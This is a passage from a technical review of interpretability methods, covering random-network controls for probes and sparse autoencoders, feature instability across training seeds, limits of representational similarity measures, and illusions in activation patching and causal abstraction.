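3. Assemble 100 test passages, 50 that activate the feature to varying degrees and 50 random ones that don't.
4. Give a second language model only the description, and ask it which of the 100 passages activate the feature.
5. Score the description by the share of correct answers. Guessing gives 0.5.

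Step 2 introduces human categories, because the language model describes the passages in words that people already use. Step 4 is meant to catch bad descriptions, but a wrong description can still score well. Suppose a feature responds to any furry pet, but the 15 strongest passages happen to be about dogs, so the model labels it "dogs". If 35 of the 50 activating passages mention dogs, the second model gets those right. Random text seldom mentions dogs, so the second model also gets nearly all the random passages right, and the wrong label scores about 0.85.

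A description that is too broad does even better. If the feature responds only to the word "dog" and its description is "animals", the second model makes mistakes only on the few random passages that mention another animal. Passages about cats and wolves would be a much harder test than random ones.

### The dead salmon

*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009) is a famous demonstration in neuroscience that an analysis can find an effect where none exists. Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it 15 photographs of people in social situations and asked it to work out what each person was feeling. They then compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest in 8,064 voxels, using a significance threshold of 0.001.

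Sixteen voxels passed, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. Given the number of voxels tested, about eight would pass by chance if each contained only independent noise. When the team corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a threshold of 0.25. The study won an Ig Nobel Prize. The Scientific American blog post *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how researchers think about correcting fMRI results.

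*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an AI counterpart to the dead salmon study, using the language model BERT with all its weights set at random. The experimenters ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it, averaged the activity over each sentence, and checked whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with whether the review was positive. Many did at the 0.05 level. The experimenters didn't correct for multiple tests, because they wanted to show what an uncorrected analysis returns, and they don't expect these correlations to survive a correction.

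A simple probe trained on each layer also predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance. A result like this can survive correction for multiple tests, because the information the probe uses can really be there. A network with random weights still gives each word its own pattern of activity, and the average over a sentence keeps a trace of which words were in it. The probe can then learn from the labels that the pattern for "awful" goes with bad reviews, even though the network itself has learned nothing about sentiment.

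A better test compares the trained network with randomised versions of itself. The same paper reports this test for three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each.

| What the probe predicts | Network | Compared with simple guessing | Compared with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a review is positive | BERT | Every layer is far better | No layer is significantly better |
| Each word's part of speech | BERT | Every layer is better | Only the middle layers are better |
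| Where a named place is on the globe | Pythia-160M | Every layer is far better | The last layers are clearly better |

In the task with places, the experimenters kept the model's learned word vectors and randomised only the later layers. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in the places' coordinates. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%, and trained layers did better than random ones. So the model has learned some geography, but much of what a probe can decode is already in the word vectors.

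A layer can fail this test and still contain the information. BERT's early layers carry parts of speech, but so do random layers fed the same words. The probe's accuracy there reflects the input, and only the increase over the random network can show what training added.

### Four failure modes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sorts the errors behind false explanations into four failure modes. The examples here are about dogs.

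| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the random seed or uncorrected tests | A probe trained on another 300 photographs gives a different "dog" direction |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | The network encodes breeds along a curve, and the researcher allows only straight directions |
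| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | "Dog" and "furry pet" predict the activity equally well |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researcher measures one thing and reports another | A probe can read "dog", and the researcher reports that the network computes it |

The random BERT result involves both estimation error and a mismatch between what was measured and what was claimed. Ordinary statistics can deal with the estimation error, and comparisons with random networks expose much of the mismatch. The paper regards non-identifiability as the deeper problem, because better estimates of the same quantities can't resolve it. For probes and sparse autoencoders, its main remedy is to restrict the range of allowed explanations, for instance by preferring simpler ones. Its emphasis on non-identifiability fits sparse autoencoders better than the film reviews,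 where it would be a mistake to conclude that the network represents sentiment even if the evidence determined the probe's direction.

### Controls for probes

Control tasks, which Barez and colleagues include in their survey of probing methods, check how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. The researcher gives every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word appears. The network could not have learned these labels in training, so a probe that predicts them in new sentences has memorised which word has which label.

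A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the arbitrary ones. Suppose a large probe identifies animal words with 95% accuracy and the arbitrary labels with 90%, while a smaller probe scores 92% and 60%. The smaller probe is slightly less accurate, but its selectivity is 32 points, compared with 5 for the large probe, so its result is stronger evidence about the network. Testing with arbitrary labels differs from shuffling the stimuli, which measures the score that unrelated systems would get, because the arbitrary labels are fixed and the probe can memorise them.

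Random networks come in several forms, each suited to a different question. Randomising every weight tests whether training mattered. Keeping the word vectors and randomising the later layers tests whether those layers add anything. Partly trained copies can show when during training the concept becomes readable. Rotating a layer's activity at random is a useful control for a claim about single units, but it can't affect an ordinary linear probe, which learns rotated weights. Twenty random networks can be enough for a test at the 0.05 level, because the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21.

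### Interpretable features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same kind of control to sparse autoencoders. They trained TopK autoencoders on the activity of trained and randomised Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Some randomised models kept the learned word vectors and others did not. A further control kept the trained weights but replaced each word's vector with fresh noise every time the word occurred, so no word had a consistent pattern.

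Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a language model name them and then test the names. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control with noisy words scored near chance. The scores separated trained from random weights more clearly in the smallest model, and also separated them in an earlier study of one-layer models that Heap and colleagues cite.

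Their likely explanation is that most words and topics are rare, so text already consists of many features of which only a few are present at a time. Random layers largely preserve this structure, and in small simulations they sometimes strengthened it. An autoencoder can therefore recover features such as "the word Tuesday" from a network that has never learned what Tuesday is. Board games may be different, since a useful chess concept such as a fork needn't be rare. Heap and colleagues point to a study in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained chess networks than in random ones.

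Heap and colleagues did find a difference that the scores did not capture when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect of more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, features mostly responded to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models. Their result counts against the average naming score, a common piece of evidence. A researcher who claims to have found a "dog" feature can respond by showing that it is also active for "puppy", "spaniel" and "it barked all night".

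Korznikov and colleagues randomized parts of the autoencoder instead of the network. They studied trained language models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, and restricted the autoencoder's training in one of three ways. They fixed the decoder's directions at random values, let those directions move only a little from their random starting points, or fixed the encoder, which determines what activates each feature. The version with slightly movable directions came close to a normally trained autoencoder on every measure. Its average naming score was 0.87, against 0.90 for normal training. It scored 0.69 against 0.72 on tests of whether a single feature can identify a concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 on tests of whether editing features changes the model's answers correctly.

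That version isn't very random, though. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which allows up to 36% of its squared length to be new. That leaves plenty of room to learn in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions have a cosine near zero. The stricter versions reproduced only about 60% of the variance in the activity, against 85% for a fully trained autoencoder, and only about 30% of the features with a fixed encoder had naming scores above 0.7. More worryingly, even these versions did well on some tests. With completely fixed directions, the best single feature could identify a concept with 70% accuracy, which matched normal training. Among more than 70,000 features, some will line up with almost any concept by chance.

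In a separate simulation, Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional activity from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much rarer than others. Four kinds of autoencoder all reproduced about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. Failing to find a feature for a rare concept is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks one. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, and they say they do not reject the method.

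### Features that change with the seed

If a dictionary lists the network's own concepts, training the autoencoder again should produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with autoencoders trained on the same data in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two dictionaries one to one to maximize overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

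Dictionaries of about 32,000 features trained on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine dictionaries trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, which suggests that limited dictionary size isn't the only reason the features differ.

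Many of the unshared features looked interpretable, so a feature that is easy to name may still not appear in another dictionary. One unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary pointed in an almost unrelated direction, with a cosine of 0.10.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the test on a larger scale, with 96 autoencoders of 16,384 features each, trained on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features had a close match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% had one in 5% or fewer. On average, a feature reappeared in 75% of runs. This is much higher than the 42% for Pythia, but Gerasimov and colleagues used a smaller dictionary and a different model, and compared only the decoder directions.

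Removing the stable features damaged the autoencoder's reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable features used the word "substring" 39% of the time, against 11% for stable features, which more often involved phrases and broader meanings. Unlike naming scores, stability also distinguished the trained model from a random one. When the team trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, although their names could still score well.

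#### Why a feature may fail to return

An unstable feature may still reflect something real. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activity from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in many different directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the 80 in nearly every run, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Two directions are enough to describe any point in a plane, so when 20 true features share one, an autoencoder can represent it with many different sets of features that work about equally well.

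The unstable features in GPT-2 behaved somewhat like this. Individual features rarely reappeared in other runs, but the region of activity they covered together closely matched from run to run. By one measure, that region has about 60% as many dimensions as the layer, so we should expect some overlap. Gerasimov and colleagues also say they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises this way. When a feature does, a researcher can defend the claim that the network encodes something about dogs in this region, but not that one particular feature is its concept of a dog.

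### Training dictionaries that agree

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should routinely report how well dictionaries from separate runs agree. They reached an average agreement of 0.80 between matched features using TopK autoencoders with suitable settings. Several newer methods try to raise agreement during training.

Each feature has an encoder direction, which detects it, and a decoder direction, which writes it back into the activity. Ordinary training lets the two diverge. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) prevents this by forcing their dot product (the sum of their entries multiplied pair by pair) to equal 1 for every feature. In Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, this made dictionaries trained from different random seeds agree more, almost eliminated dead features, which never activate, and generally improved reconstruction.

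Other gains are smaller than they look. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights, and the share of live features that recurred across three seeds in Pythia-70M rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty left only about 1,700 of the 16,384 features live, so the number that recurred rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary, though they haven't yet compared their method with training a small dictionary from the start.

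Runs can also agree because they started from the same place. Archetypal autoencoders, which tie each feature's direction to examples in the data, had seemed unusually stable. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes this to every run starting from the same directions. On a vision model, ordinary autoencoders with random starts had an instability score of 0.433, where lower is better, and archetypal ones scored 0.243. Ordinary autoencoders given the archetypal starting points scored 0.068. Agreement that comes from a shared start is not evidence about the network, so a test of consistency needs independent starts. Paulo and Belrose note a similar problem with Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection of autoencoders that all had the same random seed.

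Greater stability can come with less accurate reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues found that an older kind of autoencoder with a sparsity penalty had 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones, but it reproduced 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. They avoided this trade-off by pooling the features of several runs, keeping those most likely to recur, and briefly retraining the result.

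### Comparing concepts instead of whole layers

RSA and CKA give one score for a whole layer, which doesn't say which concepts two systems share. Two methods from 2026 try to compare the concepts themselves. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, start from dictionaries for two networks with numbered features, so that feature 7 in one should correspond to feature 7 in the other. They separate two things that "aligned" might mean. With $x_A$ and $x_B$ for the networks' responses to the same input, $E$ for an encoder and $D$ for a decoder,

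$$\text{translation: } D_B(E_A(x_A))\approx x_B,\qquad \text{concept consistency: } E_A(x_A)\approx E_B(x_B)$$

Translation means that network A's features are enough to rebuild network B's activity. Concept consistency means that the same features become active in both.

These two properties can differ only when a dictionary can describe the same pattern of activity in more than one way. Suppose both dictionaries have features for "dog", "furry" and "furry dog", and the last points halfway between the other two. When the networks are shown a poodle, A's encoder activates "dog" and "furry", while B's activates "furry dog". B's decoder can rebuild B's activity from either description, so translation succeeds even though the networks have no active feature in common. Dhimoila and colleagues found that the two properties differ on both artificial and real data.

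To check their alignment score, they showed people the pictures that most strongly activated a feature in one system and asked which of two other sets came from its counterpart. The odds of a correct choice were 2.75 times as high for features with high alignment scores as for features from dictionaries trained without any alignment. They also found that an autoencoder trained for both properties needs matching inputs for only about 1% of its data. But training two dictionaries to agree creates some of the agreement, so a researcher who uses such a method as evidence of shared concepts should also test it on new inputs and run it on a random network.

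These methods compare networks with each other, whereas a claim about human concepts needs dimensions for the human side. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, extract them from a table of similarities, which can come from people's ratings. They look for a matrix $W$ with no negative entries such that

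$$S\approx WW^{\top}$$

where $S$ is the similarity table, each row of $W$ is an item and each column is a dimension. Without the ban on negative entries, any rotation of $W$ would fit equally well. The ban rules out most rotations, and it tends to produce dimensions that apply strongly to a few items, such as "animate" or "round". To choose the number of dimensions, the method hides part of the table and sees how many dimensions predict it best.

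When Mahner and colleagues restarted the method 30 times on each of their datasets, the dimensions were largely the same, with an average reliability above 0.82. In simulations, the method detected known properties at noise levels where RSA missed them, especially properties that contributed little to the overall similarities. RSA compares a hypothesis such as "animate or not" with the whole similarity table, where every other property acts as noise, while the new method compares it with a single dimension. A researcher could extract dimensions from people's ratings and from a network's activity for the same items, and look for matches one by one. The researcher would still have to name each dimension and test the name on new items, as with an autoencoder feature.

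### Whether a dictionary has to be unique

Paulo and Belrose suggest, based on their results, treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activity rather than a list of the features the model truly uses. Different dictionaries can then each be useful. A feature that reliably filters texts about dogs is still useful even if another training run would have split it into "dog breeds" and "dog behaviour".

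Anyone who claims that the network has the concept should still show that the feature recurs across independent runs, or make the claim about a region of activity that does recur. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes the same pragmatic view but adds that even a test of usefulness needs a baseline. If a feature from a random network filters the texts equally well, the filter works because of the words in the texts, and a simple word search might work as well.

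Newer tools translate a network's activity directly into text, without using a dictionary of features. LatentQA, a tool in the survey by Barez and colleagues, fine-tunes a language model to describe this activity in words.

These tools produce ordinary language, so human categories enter at every step. A translator trained to write plausible descriptions may produce one for any activity it receives. The dead salmon study suggests a check: give the translator activity from a network with random weights, or from a network processing a text about tax law, and see whether it still produces a description of a dog.

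## Testing whether the network uses the representation

A network might not use a "dog" feature even if the feature recurs in every dictionary, has an accurate name and passes every random-network control. Networks also sometimes depend on features that barely show in their activity, and researchers who look for the strongest signals will miss them.

### An easy feature and a hard one

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 binary digits. The easy feature was the value of one particular digit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The remaining 27 digits were noise. The networks learned both features perfectly, including on new lists. Each feature determined one of the two outputs, so both played the same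 role in the task.

The team measured a feature's strength as the share of the variance in a layer's activity that its value predicts:

$$R_f^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\lVert W f_i-\phi_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i\lVert\phi_i\rVert^2}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the activity for input $i$ with the average subtracted, $f_i$ is the feature's value, and $W$ is the fitted weights. Lampinen and colleagues reported in 2025 that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard feature for about 5%. A plot of the two largest directions of variation shows two clusters, and the easy feature alone determines which cluster an input falls in. Even the units that carried information about the hard feature mostly responded more strongly to the easy one.

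A network can use a weak signal as effectively as a strong one. Suppose an easy feature moves the activity by 3 in either direction along one axis, and a hard feature moves it by 1 in either direction along another. Their variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature accounts for 90% of the total variance. If the output layer gives the hard feature's axis three times as much weight, the network will give both answers with equal confidence.

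It is a problem for RSA, however, because a network trained on both tasks looked very similar to a network trained only on the easy task and very different from one trained only on the hard task. A researcher who knew only the scores would conclude that the network does the easy task and not the hard one. The network does share a computation with the easy-task network, but the scores don't show that it also does the hard task. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why such different vision models match the brain about equally well. If the simplest features dominate the activity of every model, the scores mostly measure similarity in those features.

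Changing the measure doesn't easily solve the problem. Soft matching of units still relies on correlations, which depend on how much of a unit's variance each feature accounts for. A measure that ignored variance would give noise the same weight as signal, and in this network only two dimensions of the last hidden layer affect the outputs.

### Why the hard feature is faint

Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. Networks learn the easy feature almost at once, and features learned first tend to account for more of the variance. The easy feature's share keeps growing long after the network has mastered it, especially while performance on the hard feature is improving fastest. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still accounted for more variance.

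The rest comes from the different ways a network can compute a nonlinear feature. The simplest case is exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two digits is 1. One network might compute it by combining "at least one" with "not both", and another by combining "only the first" with "only the second".

| Digits | Hidden activity, first network | Hidden activity, second network | Output of both |
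|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1, 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1, 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The first network now represents 0, 1 and 1, 0 identically, and the second represents 0, 0 and 1, 1 identically. No transformation, even a nonlinear one, can turn either code into the other, because each loses a distinction that the other keeps. RSA with straight-line distances gives a correlation of −0.79 between the two networks, although they compute exactly the same function. An easy feature doesn't have this problem, since all the simple ways of encoding it are linearly equivalent.

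A real network can mix several such codes, which spreads the hard feature's variance over many directions. To capture all of them, the team predicted the activity from every pattern of the relevant digits instead of from the feature's value. This alone left a large gap, but the gap disappeared when they also trained the hard feature first. The method works only if the researcher already knows which inputs matter, which is rarely the case when studying a brain.

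Homomorphic encryption shows that a system can compute on data without its visible representations revealing that data. A toy version that adds 5 and 8 first adds a random key to each, say 37 and 81, and keeps only the last two digits of every sum. The encrypted numbers are 42 and 89, and their sum is 31. Subtracting both keys from 31 and adding 100 gives 13. Anyone who sees only 42, 89 and 31 learns nothing about 5, 8 or 13, although the addition has taken place. Fully homomorphic schemes extend this to any calculation built from additions and multiplications. They are too slow for many practical uses, which Lampinen and colleagues take as a hint that practical constraints push brains and networks towards more readable codes.

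### The same function with a different hidden layer

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out exactly how much freedom a network has in the simplest case, two layers with no nonlinear step. The hidden activity is $h=W_1x$ and the output is $y=W_2h$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, we can replace the weights as follows:

$$W_1\to QW_1,\qquad W_2\to W_2Q^{-1}$$

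The two changes cancel, so every output stays the same while the hidden activity becomes $Qh$. The hidden layer can also carry information that the task doesn't need, as long as the second layer cancels it. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange the hidden activity for a set of items into the shape of an elephant without changing the outputs. Conversely, changing only $W_2$ gives the network a new function without affecting its hidden activity.

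They then let networks drift through equivalent sets of weights and compared them as a neuroscientist would. RSA scores rose and fell unpredictably, even between networks that computed the same function. Linear predictivity depended more on how tightly the weights were constrained than on whether two networks computed the same function.

Some constraints do tie the hidden layer to the task, in the sense that they allow only one table of similarities between stimuli.

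| Added constraint | Does it fix the similarity table? |
|---|---|
| Good performance on new data | No |
| Robustness to noise in the input | No |
| Smallest possible weights | Yes |
| Smallest possible hidden activity and output weights | Yes |
| Robustness to noise in the weights | Yes |

A chain with one hidden unit shows why input noise and weight noise have different effects. Let $h=ax$ and $y=bh$, with $ab=1$, so that the output copies the input. Input noise reaches the output multiplied by $ab$, which is 1 whatever the value of $a$, so it doesn't favour any particular $a$. Small random errors in the two weights add an output error proportional to $a^2+b^2$, which is 2 when both weights are 1 and about 100 when they are 10 and 0.1. A network that has to work with noisy weights therefore needs the two weights to be similar in size.

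Even these constraints don't guarantee an RSA score of 1. Two networks that compute the same function will generally have different similarity tables if one minimises its weights and the other minimises its hidden activity.

Nonlinear networks can also perform the same task with very different representations. Braun and colleagues took a network that classified handwritten digits and reshaped its hidden activity for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants, while keeping its predicted label for every training image. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a representation because it tends to favour solutions with small weights, and noisy synapses may constrain real brains in a similar way. A match between two systems may therefore come from shared constraints as well as a shared task. This partly supports Yamins and Nayebi, whose convergence theorems apply only to networks without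 redundant units. But researchers can't infer a shared function from a match, or a different function from a mismatch, without some reason to think that both systems are constrained in the same way.

### Changing the activity

Under the criterion that requires both decoding and a causal effect, researchers test for the causal effect by intervening on the network's activity. Suppose a researcher has found a "dog" direction in a language model. The model is given the text "The tabby ran to the door and began to", and the researcher predicts that shifting its activity along the dog direction will raise the probability of "bark" relative to "meow".

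The usual method is activation patching, also called an interchange intervention. The model reads a second text, in which a spaniel replaces the tabby, and the researcher copies part of the resulting activity into the first run. With $h_b$ for the activity in the first run, $h_s$ for the activity in the second and $v$ for the dog direction, scaled to length 1, the new activity is

$$h_b+\big(v\cdot h_s-v\cdot h_b\big)\,v$$

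This swaps the value along $v$ without changing anything at right angles to it. The researcher can instead remove the feature by setting the value along $v$ to its average over many texts, or add it by raising the value in a text that mentions no animal. Before making each change, the researcher needs to predict what it will affect and what should stay the same. After the swap, for example, the model should still output that the animal ran to a door.

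A change in the answer is hard to interpret without comparisons. Pushing the activity equally far in random directions shows how easily any disturbance changes the output. Swapping a different feature, such as the animal's size, shows whether the effect is specific to dogs. Copying all the activity at that point shows how much effect the network's own signal has there. The researcher should then repeat the test with breeds and phrasings that were not used to find the direction, and with cases such as wolves and hairless dogs that separate being a dog from being a furry pet.

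Researchers often summarise such tests by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer. They may also find the direction $v$ with an algorithm such as distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts $v$ step by step until swapping along it produces the predicted answers as strongly as possible.

The tools researchers usually use to choose what to change can miss faint features, so Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from behaviour. If a researcher removes the easy feature and the two-task network still correctly classifies sums as odd or even, the search for features is evidently incomplete.

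### Right answers by the wrong route

A swap can also produce the predicted answer through a route that the network never normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=0\cdot h_1+2\cdot h_2+1\cdot h_3=x$$

The first unit tracks the input but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output. If we run the network on the input 1 and copy in the activity for the input 5 along the direction halfway between the first two units, the hidden activity changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The second unit is no longer 0 because the direction includes both units, so the difference in the first unit between the two inputs changes the second as well. The output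 becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, and the network behaves as if its input were 5, although the third unit still holds 1.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. The model had to complete a sentence that mentions Mary and John and then has John giving a drink to someone, so the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had found that some attention heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use the signal to pick the other name. A feed-forward layer between them seems to contribute almost nothing. The team used DAS to find two directions for the repeated name's position, one in that layer and one in the residual stream, the running total that carries the signal. In the table, 0% means the swap had no effect on the model's preference between the names, and 100% means it cancelled the preference.

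| What the swap replaced | Shift towards the wrong name | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| The whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The direction in the feed-forward layer has a considerable effect, although replacing the entire layer has a small opposite effect. To check for an illusion, Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore. They reasoned that this shouldn't matter if the network really used the direction. The effect dropped from 46.7% to 13.5%. The corresponding test on the residual-stream direction reduced its effect only slightly, to 127.5%.

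#### Whether these are illusions

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed DAS, rejected the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these directions as facts about how the network distributes information. They also showed that a direction both sides accept can fail the test. In the three-unit network, removing the ignored part of the third unit's direction reduces its effect to 20%. In GPT-2, a direction that changes at most 4.2% of the answers seemed to them to be the result of a failed search, since their own studies often reach about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that accuracy is too crude a measure here, because several components usually share the work and three with an effect this large would be enough to change the answer.

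Wu and colleagues are right that the test is unreliable in the small network. By the same calculation, the false direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the true one does. If we rescale what remains of each direction to length 1, both keep their full effect. The network has only one output, so removing the part that doesn't affect the output leaves every direction pointing the same way.

A different control, replacing the first two units together, does expose the false route. The hidden activity becomes (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1. Swapping along the false direction adds 4 to the output, and swapping along the direction at right angles to it within those two units subtracts 4. The network's own signal always contains both components, so their effects cancel. The −8% for GPT-2's whole feed-forward layer is a similar result, and it is the best evidence that the model doesn't normally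 rely on the direction DAS found there.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turned this control into a general rule in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They proved that when a state is split into parts at right angles, the effects of swapping each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of swapping the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. If swapping one direction has an effect of 150 and swapping the whole state has an effect of 100, the rest contributes −50. The direction's larger effect doesn't show that it isolates a concept more cleanly.

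They also traced much of the excess to the usual training objective for DAS, which keeps rewarding a larger effect and so selects directions that overshoot. On film reviews, the direction DAS found just before a small model's output moved the answer three times as far as changing the whole input did. Training DAS to match the effect of changing the whole input removed most of the excess at that point across 14 models. Even the direction that Makelov and colleagues accept in GPT-2's residual stream overshoots, at 140.7% against 123.6%. An excess therefore does not prove that a direction is false, but it does make the size of the effect a poor measure of the concept's importance.

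Another warning sign is activity that the network would never produce by itself. The patched state (3, 2, 1) is an example, since the second unit is 0 for every real input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common interventions often create such states. Some are harmless and others activate hidden pathways, and the paper offers no general method for telling them apart. It reduces these departures from normal activity with an extra training term, though only in simple settings. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that detection is difficult because nobody knows in advance which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

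### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Several incompatible explanations of how a whole network does a task can also pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to list the candidate explanations and apply the field's criteria to each.

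They first looked for circuits, subsets of the units and connections that can do the task on their own, and found 85 that made no errors. They then looked for interpretations of each circuit that assign every unit a logical operation, such as "and" or "or", that fits its activity. The circuits had 536 interpretations each on average, or about 45,500 in all.

They then worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps when their values were swapped. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

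As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one. Choosing the simplest interpretation didn't solve the problem either, and Méloux and colleagues ask why a quite different interpretation should be rejected merely because it involves one more unit.

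The counts may exaggerate the disagreement, since some circuits could differ only by a connection that has little effect. But the two algorithms are different explanations of how the network works, and both passed the tests.

Three studies examined this question in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different structures that were functionally interchangeable, in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and got circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons and found that alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and rarer when it was confident. So the problem persists in larger models, although its severity seems to depend on the method and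 the question.

### Maps that can fit anything

Causal abstraction matches an algorithm's steps to places in a network using an alignment map, which translates the network's activity into the algorithm's variables and back. DAS uses a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that without a restriction on the map, practically any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it.

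The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer preserves all the information about the input. A sufficiently complex map can then recover the input from the activity, calculate what the algorithm would do, and choose new activity that makes the network give that answer. Because the map itself computes the answer, the match reveals nothing about how the network does the task.

In practice, such maps fitted networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that records the order of the names, using the same kind of sentences about Mary and John. With a flexible nonlinear map, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only for a fully trained model. Causal methods therefore need random-network controls as much as probes and sparse autoencoders do.

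Despite the perfect scores, the map failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a researcher can learn one that works on new data.

### Choosing a remedy

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes of this problem. One is underspecification, where many explanations fit the same data, and the remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation. The other is overdetermination, where the network has several pathways that could each produce the behaviour alone, so researchers need to test the network with richer interventions.

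The most common restriction is to require alignment maps to be linear. This would have blocked most of the false matches in Sutter and colleagues' random networks, and *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known pretrained language model in which a nonlinear representation carries a causal variable. Most searches have been linear, though, so they could easily have missed such a case, and small recurrent networks do have nonlinear representations. Even with linear maps, Sutter and colleagues sometimes got an interchange accuracy above the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that a linear map can learn some of the task itself. They advise deciding case by case whether linearity is a reasonable assumption. Any map, linear or not, should have to work on new names, breeds or phrasings.

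Intervening on several pathways at once helps when one pathway can substitute for another. Suppose two pathways can each make a model output "bark". Removing either one alone changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them separately will conclude that the model uses neither. Removing both shows that the model needs at least one of them. However, the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of pathways, and stronger interventions are more likely to push the activity into states that the network never otherwise reaches.

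#### Comparing what the explanations permit

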